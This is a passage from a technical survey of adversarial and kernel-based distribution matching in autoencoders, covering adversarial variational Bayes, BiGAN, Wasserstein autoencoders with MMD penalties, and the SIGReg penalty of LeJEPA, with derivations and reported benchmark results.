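Each training step draws equal numbers of inputs, prior samples and noise values. Gradient ascent updates the decoder on log p(x|z), the encoder on log p(x|z) − T(x, z), and the discriminator on its classification objective. Because the encoder's objective is a single sum, the ELBO sets the balance between reconstruction and matching, which in the adversarial autoencoder depends on the learning rates.

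The discriminator T must be updated as the encoder changes. If T stays fixed for many steps, the encoder is maximizing the average of a fixed function, log p(x|z) − T(x, z), which it does best by placing all the codes for x at the single point where the function is highest. In the ELBO, the term log q(z|x) penalizes this narrowing, but here the penalty exists only to the extent that the discriminator has learned the narrower posterior. Mescheder and colleagues therefore considered it crucial to keep T close to its optimum and described a variant with several discriminator updates per encoder update, though they used one in most of their experiments.

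Adversarial Variational Bayes does not prove that training converges. If training does settle at a point where the discriminator is optimal, that point is a stationary point of the ELBO, because the neglected part of the gradient is zero. The paper also proves that if the discriminator T can represent any function of x and z, the encoder and decoder reach the global maximum of the ELBO at every Nash equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, neither the discriminator nor the encoder-decoder pair can gain by changing only its own weights.

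The proof starts from an equilibrium with encoder q*, where the discriminator T outputs log q*(z|x) − log p(z). If the encoder and decoder switch to other weights while T stays the same, their objective becomes the ELBO at the new weights plus the average of KL(q(z|x)||q*(z|x)), where q is the new encoder. This KL is zero at the equilibrium and never negative, so any weights with a higher ELBO would also give a higher objective. The equilibrium weights must therefore maximize the ELBO. If the encoder can represent any density, the decoder maximizes the likelihood and the encoder equals the true posterior. T is then log p(x|z) − log p(x), the pointwise mutual information between input and code.

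The extra KL term also shows that equilibrium is a strong assumption. Suppose there are two images, A and B, and the decoder draws A from negative codes and B from positive ones. The encoder outputs −|η| for A and +|η| for B, where η is standard normal noise. The ELBO is at its maximum of −log 2, and the ideal T is log 2 for codes on the correct side of zero and minus infinity for codes on the wrong side. If the encoder and decoder swap sides together while T stays fixed, reconstruction stays perfect and −T becomes infinite. The swap improves their objective, so the optimum is not an equilibrium. Gradient descent takes small steps and would not make this jump, so the example is not a problem in practice, but it does make the local result the more useful of the two guarantees.

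### When the discriminator ignores the input

If T can depend only on z, its optimal value is log q(z) − log p(z), where the aggregated posterior q(z) replaces the individual posteriors q(z|x). This restricted T is the discriminator of the adversarial autoencoder, which Mescheder and colleagues describe as a crude approximation to their method that can still give good samples. By Hoffman and Johnson's identity, the approximation leaves out exactly the mutual information between input and code.

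Matching q(z) to the prior only weakly constrains each posterior. Suppose the data are numbers x from N(0, 2), the prior is N(0, 1), and the decoder is fixed at N(z, 1). This model fits the data exactly, and its true posterior is N(x/2, ½). The deterministic encoder z = x/√2 produces codes that follow N(0, 1), so no discriminator that receives only z can distinguish them from the prior. Among all encoders with this property, it has the lowest squared reconstruction error. Yet its posterior for each x is a single point at 0.71x, whereas the true posterior has mean 0.5x and standard deviation 0.71. A discriminator that also receives x would detect the mismatch, because the encoder always gives the same code for a given x.

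The mismatch may not matter to someone who only wants to sample new data, but it matters when the goal is the posterior, for example when a statistician wants to know which hidden causes could have produced an observation.

### Adaptive contrast

A posterior for one image is usually far narrower than the prior, so the discriminator can separate the two almost perfectly, and it then estimates their ratio badly. The remedy of Mescheder and colleagues, which they call adaptive contrast, inserts a third distribution r(z|x) with a known density between the two:

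KL(q(z|x)||p(z)) = KL(q(z|x)||r(z|x)) + E over q(z|x) of [log r(z|x) − log p(z)].

The discriminator T only has to estimate the first term. If r is a Gaussian with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the codes of x, and the prior is standard normal, the second term is given by Kingma and Welling's formula. The KL divergence does not change when both distributions are shifted and rescaled together, so T can compare the normalized code (z − μ)/σ with a standard normal. It then only has to learn how the posterior's shape differs from a Gaussian.

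For the half-normal posteriors of the two-image example, the KL to the prior is 0.69 nats and the KL to the fitted Gaussian is 0.19. Fitting a Gaussian helps much more when the posterior is narrow. A Gaussian posterior with variance 0.0001 centred at 1 has a KL of 4.61 nats to the prior and zero to its fitted Gaussian.

The method needs the mean and variance of the codes for every input, and estimating them from many samples per image would be slow. For MNIST, Mescheder and colleagues built each code coordinate as a sum of learned noise variables multiplied by coefficients that depend on x. The mean and variance of the noise variables are then estimated only once per minibatch, and those of each image's codes are calculated from them and the coefficients. This encoder is less flexible than the theory allows.

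Other methods also build known terms into the discriminator so that it has less to learn. For a model of faces with 64-dimensional codes, Mescheder and colleagues added log p(z) explicitly, so the discriminator had to learn only the encoder's density. Huszár suggested adding the decoder's log-likelihood, because T approaches log p(x|z) plus a constant as the encoder approaches the true posterior.

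### Experiments

*Adversarial Variational Bayes* first tested its method without an autoencoder, on a standard statistical example that models the effects of coaching in eight schools. The posterior over the model's ten unknown parameters has several modes. The reference was a 500,000-step simulation with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples the posterior directly. The adversarial method reproduced the modes and came closer to the reference than two methods with Gaussian posteriors, which concentrated on one mode. Adaptive contrast made training more robust.

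The second test used a dataset of four binary images of 2 by 2 pixels and a two-dimensional code. The best possible result was known, because no model can reach an average log-likelihood above −log 4, or −1.386, on this dataset.

| | VAE | Adversarial variational Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood (nats) | −1.568 | −1.403 |
| ELBO (nats) | −1.697 | about −1.421 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.0885 | 0.0058 |
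| KL from aggregated posterior to prior (nats) | about 0.165 | about 0.026 |

The VAE covered the plane with four Gaussian blobs, which cannot fill a standard normal without overlapping. The adversarial encoder divided the plane into four regions that together nearly filled the prior, so the decoder could distinguish the images, and codes sampled from the prior resembled those it was trained on. The adversarial model's log-likelihood was 0.017 nats below the optimum, compared with 0.182 for the VAE.

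Binarized MNIST, in which every pixel is black or white, was a harder test of the discriminator. The log-likelihoods below come from annealed importance sampling with 1,000 intermediate distributions on 2,048 test images.

| Model | Code dimensions | Estimated ELBO (nats) | Log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 8 | −98.1 | −90.9 |
| Adversarial, without adaptive contrast | 8 | −83.6 | −91.2 |
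| Adversarial, with adaptive contrast | 8 | −96.3 | −89.6 |
| VAE | 32 | −87.2 | −81.9 |
| Adversarial, with adaptive contrast | 32 | −79.5 | −80.2 |

The ELBO cannot exceed the log-likelihood, because it is a lower bound. Without adaptive contrast, the estimated ELBO was 7.6 nats above the log-likelihood, so the discriminator must have greatly underestimated the KL divergence. This made the penalty on the encoder too weak, and the model did slightly worse than the VAE. With adaptive contrast, the estimated ELBO was below the log-likelihood at 8 dimensions, as it should be, but 0.7 nats above it at 32. The log-likelihood was estimated with annealed importance sampling, which tends to underestimate it, so this smaller discrepancy may not come from the discriminator.

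The 32-dimensional model's lead of 1.7 nats over the VAE is larger than the reported uncertainty of ±0.4 on each score, but it does not isolate the effect of the encoder. In a supplementary experiment, Mescheder and colleagues gave the same decoder to their method, a plain VAE and two other VAEs with flexible posteriors. With a fully connected decoder, their method reached −83.7 and the plain VAE −85.0. With a convolutional decoder and 32 dimensions, all four methods scored between −81.6 and −82.1, even though the adversarial method had a tighter bound, with an estimated ELBO 3 nats better than the plain VAE's. Mescheder and colleagues therefore questioned whether a good generative model always needs a strong encoder.

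### Prior-contrastive and joint-contrastive methods

Huszár independently arrived at the same algorithm in 2017 and placed it in a wider scheme. He calls it prior-contrastive, because the classifier contrasts the encoder's codes with samples of the prior. The ELBO can also be written, with a constant that depends only on the data, as

ELBO = −KL(q(z|x) p_data(x) || p(z) p(x|z)) + constant,

averaged over the dataset. Methods based on this form are joint-contrastive. Their discriminator compares a real input and its code with a prior sample and the output that the decoder generates from it. The whole ELBO, including reconstruction, is now in the density ratio, so the decoder's likelihood p(x|z) needs no formula either.

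This version can train the encoder, but not a decoder whose likelihood has no formula. The KL divergence averages over real inputs and their codes, so the decoder's weights affect it only through the density ratio. The gradient from the ratio's dependence on the weights averages to zero for the encoder, but it is the decoder's entire gradient. Huszár sketched a way to recover this gradient by differentiating through the discriminator's training steps, but did not test it.

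Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues (*Adversarially Learned Inference*, 2016) and Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (*Adversarial Feature Learning*, 2016) had already trained both networks with the joint discriminator, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Donahue and colleagues named the model the bidirectional GAN, or BiGAN. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages over both kinds of pair, so gradients reach the decoder through the images it generates, and the objective is not the ELBO.

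If the two joint distributions match, so do all the conditional ones, and the encoder equals the true posterior. If the encoder and decoder are also deterministic, they invert each other. Every pair from the decoder satisfies x = Dec(z), so the encoder's pairs, which have the same distribution, satisfy it too, and x = Dec(Enc(x)) for almost every input. This happens even though, as *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) notes, neither network receives the other's output during training.

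In practice the distributions do not match perfectly, and the model has no reconstruction loss to compensate. Dumoulin and colleagues found that reconstructions were sharp but often had the wrong colour, style or object position, and sometimes showed a different object. Reconstructions were less faithful on CIFAR-10, whose images are arguably more complex, and they took poor reconstructions as a sign of underfitting. Adversarial variational Bayes trains on reconstruction directly, and Mescheder and colleagues describe this as its main advantage over BiGAN.

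Dumoulin and colleagues also tested whether learning an encoder helps a GAN cover its data, using 25 Gaussian clusters on a grid. Over ten runs with random settings, their model covered 13.4 clusters on average and a GAN covered 10.4, but the standard deviations were 5.8 and 9.2, so the difference could be chance. A VAE covered all 25 and reconstructed best, but it spread probability into the gaps between the clusters and left holes in the code space.

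On images of house numbers with 1,000 labels, a classifier trained on features from their encoder had an error rate of 19.1%, slightly higher than the adversarial autoencoder's 17.7%. The error rate fell to 7.4% when the discriminator learned to classify, but that result is only weak evidence about the codes.

The adversarial game is only one way to handle an implicit posterior, and Huszár also proposed replacing the classifier with a denoiser. The encoder's update needs only the gradient of log q(z|x) with respect to z, and not its value. A network trained to remove a little Gaussian noise of variance s² from codes learns approximately

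denoised z = z + s² ∇ log q(z|x),

so subtracting z and dividing by s² gives the gradient. The denoiser works even when the posterior and the prior hardly overlap, which makes it more useful early in training. It gives no estimate of the ELBO itself, however, and the gradient belongs to the distribution of noisy codes rather than clean ones. An imperfect denoiser may also output a vector field that is not the gradient of any function, in which case the encoder is no longer descending a fixed loss.

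| Method | What the network compares | Divergence | Decoder without a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial autoencoder | codes with prior samples | Jensen-Shannon | no |
| Adversarial variational Bayes | input and code with input and prior sample | KL | no |
| Huszár's joint-contrastive method | input and code with generated output and prior sample | KL | only if it is fixed |
| BiGAN and adversarially learned inference | input and code with generated output and prior sample | Jensen-Shannon | yes |
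| Huszár's denoising method | noisy codes with clean codes | KL, gradient only | no |

Huszár compared the prior-contrastive, joint-contrastive and denoising methods on a toy problem in which either of two hidden variables could explain a large observation. He found no systematic difference between the methods, and accuracy depended mostly on the encoder's architecture. Two hidden variables are too few to test the methods' main weaknesses, which arise when distributions barely overlap.

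*Kernel Implicit Variational Inference* also avoids a classifier. It writes the density ratio as a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the samples and finds the weights by regularized least squares. This takes one matrix inversion, so no second network needs retraining as the encoder changes. The method fits p/q rather than q/p because the squared error is then an average over codes from q, as the KL divergence is. For autoencoders, it still relies on adaptive contrast.

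### Implicit posteriors in 2025 and 2026

Recent applications still use the pair discriminator when the posterior itself is of interest. Luo and Ji (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for High-Dimensional Item Factor Analysis*, used it to infer personality traits from questionnaires. Their decoder is a standard psychometric model whose weights measure how strongly each question reflects each trait. They combined adaptive contrast with importance weighting, which tightens the ELBO by averaging over several codes per respondent, and compared the result with an importance-weighted autoencoder that has a Gaussian encoder.

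On 515,707 responses to a 50-question personality test, both methods recovered the expected five traits. The adversarial method had a higher reported held-out likelihood but took 244 seconds on average, compared with 86 for the other method. The likelihood comparison may be unreliable for the same reason as the early MNIST result. Importance weights require q(z|x), and for an implicit encoder that density has to come from the discriminator, so errors in the discriminator lead to errors in the likelihood.

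The simulations are better evidence, because Luo and Ji knew the true question weights. When the traits followed a normal distribution, the two methods were about equally accurate. When the traits came from a mixture of three Gaussians, where one would expect a flexible encoder to help, the adversarial method had lower errors.

*Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) uses the discriminator a second time, to filter the encoder's codes. It accepts a code z with probability

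p(x|z) / (p(x|z) + M exp T(x, z)),

where M is a constant. With an ideal T, codes that the encoder produces too often are more likely to be rejected. As M grows, the accepted codes approach the true posterior, but fewer and fewer pass. On a regression task that predicts the strength of concrete, where the codes are the weights of a small neural network, the filter lowered the error from 7.09 to 5.68. Tripling the width of the networks without the filter only lowered it to 6.71.

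The gain depended heavily on how much the discriminator trained. In a separate test on the same data, two discriminator updates after every five encoder updates gave an error of 5.70. With 25 discriminator updates instead of two, the error rose to 11.33, and the filter accepted about one code in 5,000. Updating the discriminator after every encoder step gave an error of 8.81. Errors of 11.33 and 8.81 are both worse than the error with no filter.

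The theory behind keeping the discriminator close to its optimum concerns the optimum over infinitely many samples, so these numbers don't necessarily contradict it. A network trained hard on a limited number of samples can learn to separate them almost perfectly, which makes its logits extreme. That would explain the low acceptance rate, since exp T appears in the denominator. Luo and Ji, in contrast, got better results with larger discriminators, and they gave the discriminator a learning rate several times that of the encoder. The right amount of discriminator training evidently has to be found by trial for each problem.

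On MNIST, *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* reports a negative log-likelihood of 81.8 nats, against 83.7 for adversarial variational Bayes. The 83.7 figure is one of the older method's weaker results, from a fully connected decoder. Its best model in the 2017 experiments reached 80.2.

Semi-implicit posteriors avoid the discriminator altogether. They date from 2018, and *A Kernel Approach for Semi-implicit Variational Inference* (2026) and *A Scalable Variational Bayes Approach* (2025) still build on them. A network turns noise into the parameters ψ of a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and the code comes from that distribution:

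q(z|x) = ∫ q(z|ψ) q(ψ|x) dψ.

The network's distribution over ψ has no formula, so neither does the mixture, but each component q(z|ψ) does. Averaging the densities of a few sampled components, including the one that produced z, gives a lower bound on the ELBO that becomes exact as the number of components grows. An encoder trained on this bound cannot benefit from a discriminator's mistakes, which is what happened on MNIST without adaptive contrast. On all six regression datasets in *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling*, the original semi-implicit method had a lower error than adversarial variational Bayes, although the differences were mostly small.

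## The Wasserstein autoencoder: a discriminator compared with a kernel penalty

The adversarial autoencoder has no likelihood bound, and in 2015 there was no theory of what its reconstruction and matching steps minimize together. Tolstikhin and colleagues derived one from optimal transport in *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders*. Their argument allows any measure of mismatch between the codes and the prior, so they trained the same autoencoder in two ways, with a discriminator and with a kernel statistic that needs no second network.

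### Moving one distribution onto another

Optimal transport measures how far apart two distributions are by the cheapest way of moving probability from one to the other. A transport plan is a joint distribution over pairs (x, y) in which x follows the data and y follows the model. It specifies where the probability at each x goes. Given a cost c(x, y), such as the squared difference between two images, the optimal transport cost is

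W = min over plans of E[c(x, y)].

With the squared distance as the cost, the square root of W is the 2-Wasserstein distance.

Suppose that every data point is the number 0 and that the model always outputs a. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 for every a other than 0, so it doesn't indicate which way to change a. The only transport plan moves everything from 0 to a, and its transport cost is a², which falls smoothly as a approaches 0. Real images probably fill only a thin subset of pixel space, so the data and an imperfect model's outputs may also barely overlap.

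Nobody can search over all joint distributions of images directly. The problem becomes simpler when the model draws a code z from the prior and a deterministic decoder G turns it into an image. Tolstikhin and colleagues use a theorem from an earlier paper by the same group:

W = min over encoders with q(z) = p(z) of E[c(x, G(z))].

The right side is the best reconstruction cost of any encoder whose aggregated posterior is exactly the prior.

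The proof turns each encoder that satisfies the constraint into a transport plan with the same cost, and each plan into such an encoder. If an encoder satisfies the constraint, its codes z follow the prior, so the decoded outputs G(z) follow the model's distribution and the pairs (x, G(z)) form a valid transport plan. The plan's cost is the reconstruction cost, which therefore cannot be lower than W. Conversely, any plan defines an encoder. Given a data point x, the encoder draws y from the plan, then draws z from the prior restricted to the codes that G maps to y, of which there is at least one. Over all pairs (x, y), these codes follow the prior because y follows the model's distribution. Since G(z) = y, the reconstruction cost equals the plan's cost, so the two minima are equal.

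The second half of the proof fails for a decoder that adds noise, because z then no longer determines y. For squared error, the lowest reconstruction cost plus the total variance of the noise is still an upper bound on W.

As a simple check, suppose the data follow N(0, 4), the prior is N(0, 1) and the decoder is G(z) = z. The optimal transport plan halves every data point, moving it a mean squared distance of 1. The encoder z = x/2 produces codes that follow N(0, 1), and its mean squared reconstruction error is also 1. A plain autoencoder would choose z = x, which reconstructs perfectly but gives the codes a variance of 4.

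### What a finite penalty measures

Training cannot enforce q(z) = p(z) exactly, so Tolstikhin and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty:

E[c(x, G(z))] + λ D(q(z), p(z)).

Here D is any divergence and λ is a fixed weight. If the reconstruction cost is squared error and a discriminator estimates D, this is the adversarial autoencoder's objective. Tolstikhin et al. presented the theorem as the first theoretical justification they knew of for that method.

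The justification is only approximate. An encoder that satisfies the constraint incurs no penalty, so the minimum of the new objective over encoders is a lower bound on W, and reducing it does not guarantee that W falls. In the example above, let D be the KL divergence and λ = 10. The encoder z = 0.547x has a reconstruction error of 0.82 and a penalty of 0.09, and the total of 0.91 is below the true transport cost of 1. The gap shrinks as λ grows. The adversarial version has a further gap because the trained discriminator only approximates D.

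Husain, Nock and Williamson (2019), in *Adversarial Networks and Autoencoders*, worked out what the objective does measure at a finite weight. They compared it with a GAN whose discriminator judges whole images and is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes no faster than its input. If D belongs to the family of f-divergences, which includes the KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences, the autoencoder's objective is at least as large as that GAN's, and the two are equal if the decoder is invertible. The GAN's objective has the form

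min over distributions P′ of W(data, P′) + λ D(P′, model).

It moves the data a little, to an intermediate distribution P′, and uses the divergence only for the remaining difference.

Two assumptions limit the result. The cost must obey the triangle inequality, which squared distance violates. Going from 0 to 2 costs 4, but stopping at 1 on the way costs 1 + 1 = 2. The decoder must also be able to produce every point of the input space, which a decoder that turns 64 numbers into 12,288 pixel values cannot do. Husain and colleagues also mention the Sinkhorn autoencoder of 2018, which uses a Wasserstein distance between the codes and the prior as its penalty. Its objective is an upper bound on the transport cost, so lowering the objective does limit that cost.

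### The two penalties step by step

Both versions begin a training step by encoding n images x₁, …, xₙ into codes z̃₁, …, z̃ₙ and drawing n samples z₁, …, zₙ from the prior.

In the discriminator version, the discriminator D then takes the same classification step as in the adversarial autoencoder, and the encoder and decoder together go down the gradient of

(1/n) Σᵢ [c(xᵢ, G(z̃ᵢ)) − λ log D(z̃ᵢ)].

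Here λ, rather than the step sizes, sets the balance between reconstruction and matching the prior. Tolstikhin and colleagues added the known log p(z) to the discriminator's output, as Mescheder and colleagues did.

The kernel version replaces the discriminator with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. A kernel k(z, z′) is a similarity score, here 1 when two points coincide and close to 0 when they are far apart. The squared MMD compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them:

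MMD² = E k(z, z′) + E k(z̃, z̃′) − 2 E k(z, z̃),

where z and z′ are independent samples of the prior and z̃ and z̃′ are independent codes. If the codes crowd into one corner of the space, they resemble one another more than they resemble samples of the prior, and the value rises. For the kernels called characteristic, it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The batch estimate averages over pairs and is unbiased because it leaves out pairs of a point with itself. A batch of 100 images gives 4,950 pairs of codes, 4,950 pairs of prior samples and 10,000 mixed pairs. One gradient step then updates the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss plus λ MMD². The penalty's gradient pulls each code toward prior samples and pushes it away from other codes.

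The kernel penalty is a fixed function of the codes, so there is no second network to train. But the designer has to choose the kernel in advance, whereas a discriminator can learn where the two distributions differ. The number of samples needed for an accurate MMD estimate grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, which had been a problem for earlier methods that applied MMD to whole images. Codes usually have no more than 100 dimensions, so Tolstikhin and colleagues expected ordinary batches to be enough.

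### Why the Gaussian kernel ignored outlying codes

Tolstikhin and colleagues first tried the Gaussian kernel, exp(−r²/C), where r is the distance between two points. Some codes ended up far from the prior, and the penalty did not bring them back. The inverse multiquadric kernel, C/(C + r²), solved the problem.

A prior sample pulls on a code at distance r with a strength equal to the slope of the kernel, which is (2r/C) · exp(−r²/C) for the Gaussian kernel and (2r/C) · 1/(1 + r²/C)² for the inverse multiquadric. Tolstikhin and colleagues set C to the expected squared distance between two prior samples, which is 2dσ² for a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance σ². Their CelebA model has 64 latent dimensions and a prior variance of 2, so C is 256. At r² = C, a typical squared distance, the factors multiplying 2r/C are 0.37 and 0.25, so the Gaussian kernel pulls about 1.5 times as hard. At r²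 = 10C, they are 0.000045 and 0.0083, so the inverse multiquadric pulls about 180 times as hard.

Codes can easily be that far out early in training, before the encoder's outputs have a sensible scale. A Gaussian kernel whose width adapts to the current codes would still affect them, but the batch estimate would no longer give an unbiased gradient. With the same width for both kernels, the inverse multiquadric still worked significantly better than the Gaussian. On MNIST, Tolstikhin and colleagues also tried briefly pretraining the encoder to match the prior's mean and covariance, which made almost no difference.

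### Results on faces

The main comparison used CelebA and 64-dimensional codes. Tolstikhin and colleagues computed the FID from 10,000 generated images. They also measured sharpness as the variance of an edge filter's output, which is low for blurry images.

| Images | FID | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 63 | 0.003 |
| Autoencoder with MMD penalty | 55 | 0.006 |
| Autoencoder with discriminator | 42 | 0.006 |
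| Real images | 2 | 0.02 |

The discriminator gave the best images, and in some cases it also seemed to match the codes to the prior more closely. But its training was less stable, while the MMD version trained as steadily as a variational autoencoder. Sample quality depended strongly on how closely the codes matched the prior, and even slight differences could affect it.

The models differed in more than the penalty. The weight λ was 100 for MMD and 1 for the discriminator, and the VAE was trained with a lower learning rate and no batch normalization. *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* also does not report the spread of results over repeated runs.

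El-Geresy and Gündüz (2025), in *Adversarial Jamming for Autoencoder Distribution Matching*, compared the VAE and MMD more cleanly, using the same networks and settings and changing only the matching term. On CelebA with 64 dimensions, the VAE had an FID of 50.1 and MMD had 44.2. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 105.3 and 87.1. MMD therefore kept its advantage over the VAE, but they did not rerun the discriminator version, so the discriminator's 13-point lead over MMD is still based on the 2017 numbers.

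El-Geresy and Gündüz also tested a new adversary, a second autoencoder that transmits a Gaussian signal over a channel where the image codes act as noise. For a given noise power, Gaussian noise disrupts a Gaussian signal most, so an encoder trained to disrupt the transmission should produce Gaussian codes. This method's FID was 46.9 on CelebA and 91.1 on CIFAR-10, between those of the other two methods.

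They also measured the correlation between code coordinates, using the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when the coordinates are uncorrelated. On CelebA it was 0.74 with MMD and 0.02 for the VAE. The determinant is a product of 64 factors, so it can be small even when most of them are close to 1. If the codes were Gaussian, the correlations would add −½ log 0.02, or 1.96 nats, to the VAE's divergence from the prior, compared with 0.15 nats for MMD.

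### Codes with more dimensions than the data

All the 2017 experiments used deterministic encoders, with code sizes close to the presumed intrinsic dimension of the data. Mondal and colleagues' theorem implies that a deterministic encoder cannot match the prior when the code size exceeds the data's true intrinsic dimension.

Rubenstein, Schölkopf and Tolstikhin (2018) studied such a case in *On the Latent Space of Wasserstein Auto-Encoders*. They used only the MMD version because they found that the instability of adversarial training made experiments hard to reproduce. Their "fading squares" are images of 32 by 32 pixels with a grey square in the centre, whose shade varies across the images from black to white in steps of 0.001. A single number describes each image, but the codes had two dimensions, with a uniform prior over a box.

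The deterministic encoder mapped the images onto a curve that curled up to cover the box. The curve only had to cover the box well enough to keep the penalty low on one batch. The mismatch was hard to notice when 100 codes were plotted, but the curve was obvious with 1,000. Larger batches made it curl more tightly.

The random encoder mapped each image to a uniform distribution over a small rectangle. It learned thin, tall rectangles, with one coordinate encoding the shade and the other filled with noise, and its codes matched the prior.

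In this small example, the decoder gave good images even between the folds of the curve, but the proportions were wrong. The average brightness of a generated square should be uniformly distributed, and Rubenstein and colleagues checked this with 100,000 samples from each of five models of each type. The deterministic models consistently deviated more from uniformity than the random ones, which did about as well as VAEs. A similar fault on MNIST would mean too few 3s and too many 7s, even if every digit looked right.

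Results on the same dataset may explain why the discriminator produced better faces in 2017. In preliminary runs with a deterministic encoder and a discriminator, the curve kept moving through the box, so the decoder trained on a much larger part of the prior than it did with MMD, where the curve soon stopped. Rubenstein and colleagues raised the possibility that this also happens on CelebA, in which case the discriminator's better images came partly from its instability.

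They then trained small networks on CelebA with four code sizes, five times for each setting. The reconstruction error below is for the deterministic encoder, and the random encoder's error was nearly identical.

| Code dimensions | FID, deterministic | FID, random | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 6457 |
| 64 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 6364 |
| 128 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 6301 |
| 256 | 147.6 | 139.8 | 6265 |

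Larger codes always improved reconstruction, but samples became much worse at 256 dimensions. The random encoder, which should have filled the surplus dimensions with noise, hardly helped. In most dimensions its variance had shrunk, typically to below e⁻¹⁰, so it had become almost deterministic.

Rubenstein and colleagues were unsure of the cause and suggested an optimization problem or a weakness of MMD. The incentive to drop noise, which also affects the adversarial autoencoder, may be enough to explain it, because the penalty is unlikely to detect the gaps from a batch of a hundred codes in 256 dimensions.

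Their remedy was an extra penalty on the logarithm of each variance:

(λ₁/N) Σₙ Σⱼ |log σⱼ²(xₙ)|.

This term is zero when the noise in a dimension has variance 1. For the codes to match a standard normal prior, the mean in that dimension must then always be 0, so the dimension carries no information. With 256 dimensions and a well-chosen λ₁, the model's samples were about as good as those of the best deterministic model, which had 64 dimensions, and its reconstructions were better. With 32 dimensions the penalty did not help, since every dimension was already needed.

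The remedy restores part of the VAE's per-input penalty, which the Wasserstein autoencoder had removed. For small σ, that penalty grows like ½|log σ²| in each dimension, so the new term approximates this part of it, with an adjustable weight. The means can still spread out, as long as all the codes together match the prior. The designer now has to tune λ₁ instead of the code size.

An adjustable weight has its own advantages. Rubenstein and colleagues trained random encoders on simple drawings that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position, and tested whether separate code dimensions captured separate factors. Their best model scored 98.8% with a reconstruction error of 94, while the best β-VAE, a VAE with a heavier KL penalty, scored 85.4% with an error of 156.

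### Density estimates and random projections

A later alternative to both penalties estimates the density of the codes directly. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2023), in *Matching Aggregate Posteriors in the Variational Autoencoder*, set aside a new random part of the training data in each epoch, encode it and place a small Gaussian on each code. The average of these Gaussians estimates q(z), which gives a formula for the log ratio of q(z) to the prior and so for KL(q(z)||p(z)). Such estimates depend heavily on the width of the Gaussians, especially in many dimensions, so Saha and colleagues calculate the width in advance from the prior, the number of dimensions and the number of codes. They use the method with more than 100 dimensions.

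They describe their objective as an evidence lower bound, but one step of the derivation breaks the bound. That step starts with a code drawn from q(z) regardless of the input, then replaces it with the input's own code in the reconstruction term. In the earlier example of two images with half-normal posteriors, reconstruction is perfect and q(z) equals the prior, so this objective would be 0, which is higher than −log 2, the maximum average log-likelihood for any model of two equally frequent images.

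Another approach reduces the problem to one dimension. Projecting the codes onto a line through the origin gives one number per code. If the codes follow N(0, I), these numbers follow N(0, 1) for any such line. The Cramér-Wold theorem implies the converse, that if every projection follows N(0, 1), the codes follow N(0, I). Statisticians have many tests for one-dimensional distributions, and a penalty can average one of them over random directions.

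Balestriero and LeCun (2025) built such a penalty for a model with no decoder. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the encoder maps different crops of an image to vectors, called embeddings, and training makes them agree. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every image makes them agree perfectly, a failure known as collapse. Earlier methods avoided collapse with additions such as a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder. *LeJEPA* instead requires the embeddings to follow N(0, I).

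They chose this target to suit the way such encoders are evaluated, not to make sampling possible. The encoder is frozen, and a simple classifier is trained on its embeddings for tasks not known in advance. If the embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, there is always some task on which a regularized linear classifier has a larger bias than it would with equal variances. For two kinds of nonlinear classifier, they prove under further conditions that the isotropic Gaussian minimizes the bias.

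The penalty, called SIGReg, draws fresh random directions at every step and projects the N embeddings of a batch onto each. For each direction it computes the Epps-Pulley statistic:

N ∫ |φ̂(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, with φ̂(t) = (1/N) Σⱼ e^(i t hⱼ).

Here hⱼ are the projected values and w(t) is a Gaussian weight. The empirical characteristic function φ̂ has the averages of cos(t hⱼ) and sin(t hⱼ) as its real and imaginary parts, and e^(−t²/2) is the characteristic function of a standard normal. A sum over 17 values of t between −5 and 5 approximates the integral. The penalty is the average over all directions.

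The amount of computation grows in proportion to the batch size, since there are no pairs to compare. Several processors can share the work by exchanging only averages, and no single embedding can produce a very large gradient. The batch estimate has a bias proportional to 1/N, which Balestriero and LeCun found harmless even with 16 images.

This method is closely related to the kernel penalty of 2017. With exact integration, the statistic for one direction is a squared MMD between the projected values and a standard normal, as Balestriero and LeCun note. Their weight e^(−t²/2) corresponds to a Gaussian kernel, the one that had ignored outlying codes. But the projection of a distance r onto a random direction in d dimensions is roughly normal with variance r²/d, and averaging the kernel over directions gives approximately

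(1 + r²/d)^(−1/2).

This function falls off even more slowly than the inverse multiquadric kernel of Tolstikhin and colleagues, so random projections should keep pulling on distant embeddings.

A linear classifier on the frozen embeddings of a large vision transformer trained this way reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 50 networks from eight architecture families, trained on a ten-class subset, all reached 91.5% to 95% accuracy. On galaxy images, small models trained from scratch on 11,000 examples beat DINOv2 and DINOv3, two leading vision models trained on vast numbers of natural images.

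In a separate test on ImageNet, accuracy was 72.2% with batches of 128 images and between 74.1% and 74.7% with batches of 256 to 1,024. Increasing the number of directions from 512 to 2,048 added about half a percentage point with the standard 17 values of t.

### What the projection test misses

Researchers soon applied the penalty to other tasks. *SegReg* (2026) uses it for medical image segmentation and adds a second term that pulls the embedding of each voxel (a small cube of the scan) towards the average embedding of its class. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses it in a world model, a network that learns from video-like input how a scene changes.

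The strongest criticism concerns batch size. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) generated batches of 256 embeddings with 64 dimensions, but confined each batch to a 48-dimensional subspace. They adjusted the points by gradient descent to lower the penalty, as training would, then applied a threshold that 95% of true Gaussian batches pass. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32.

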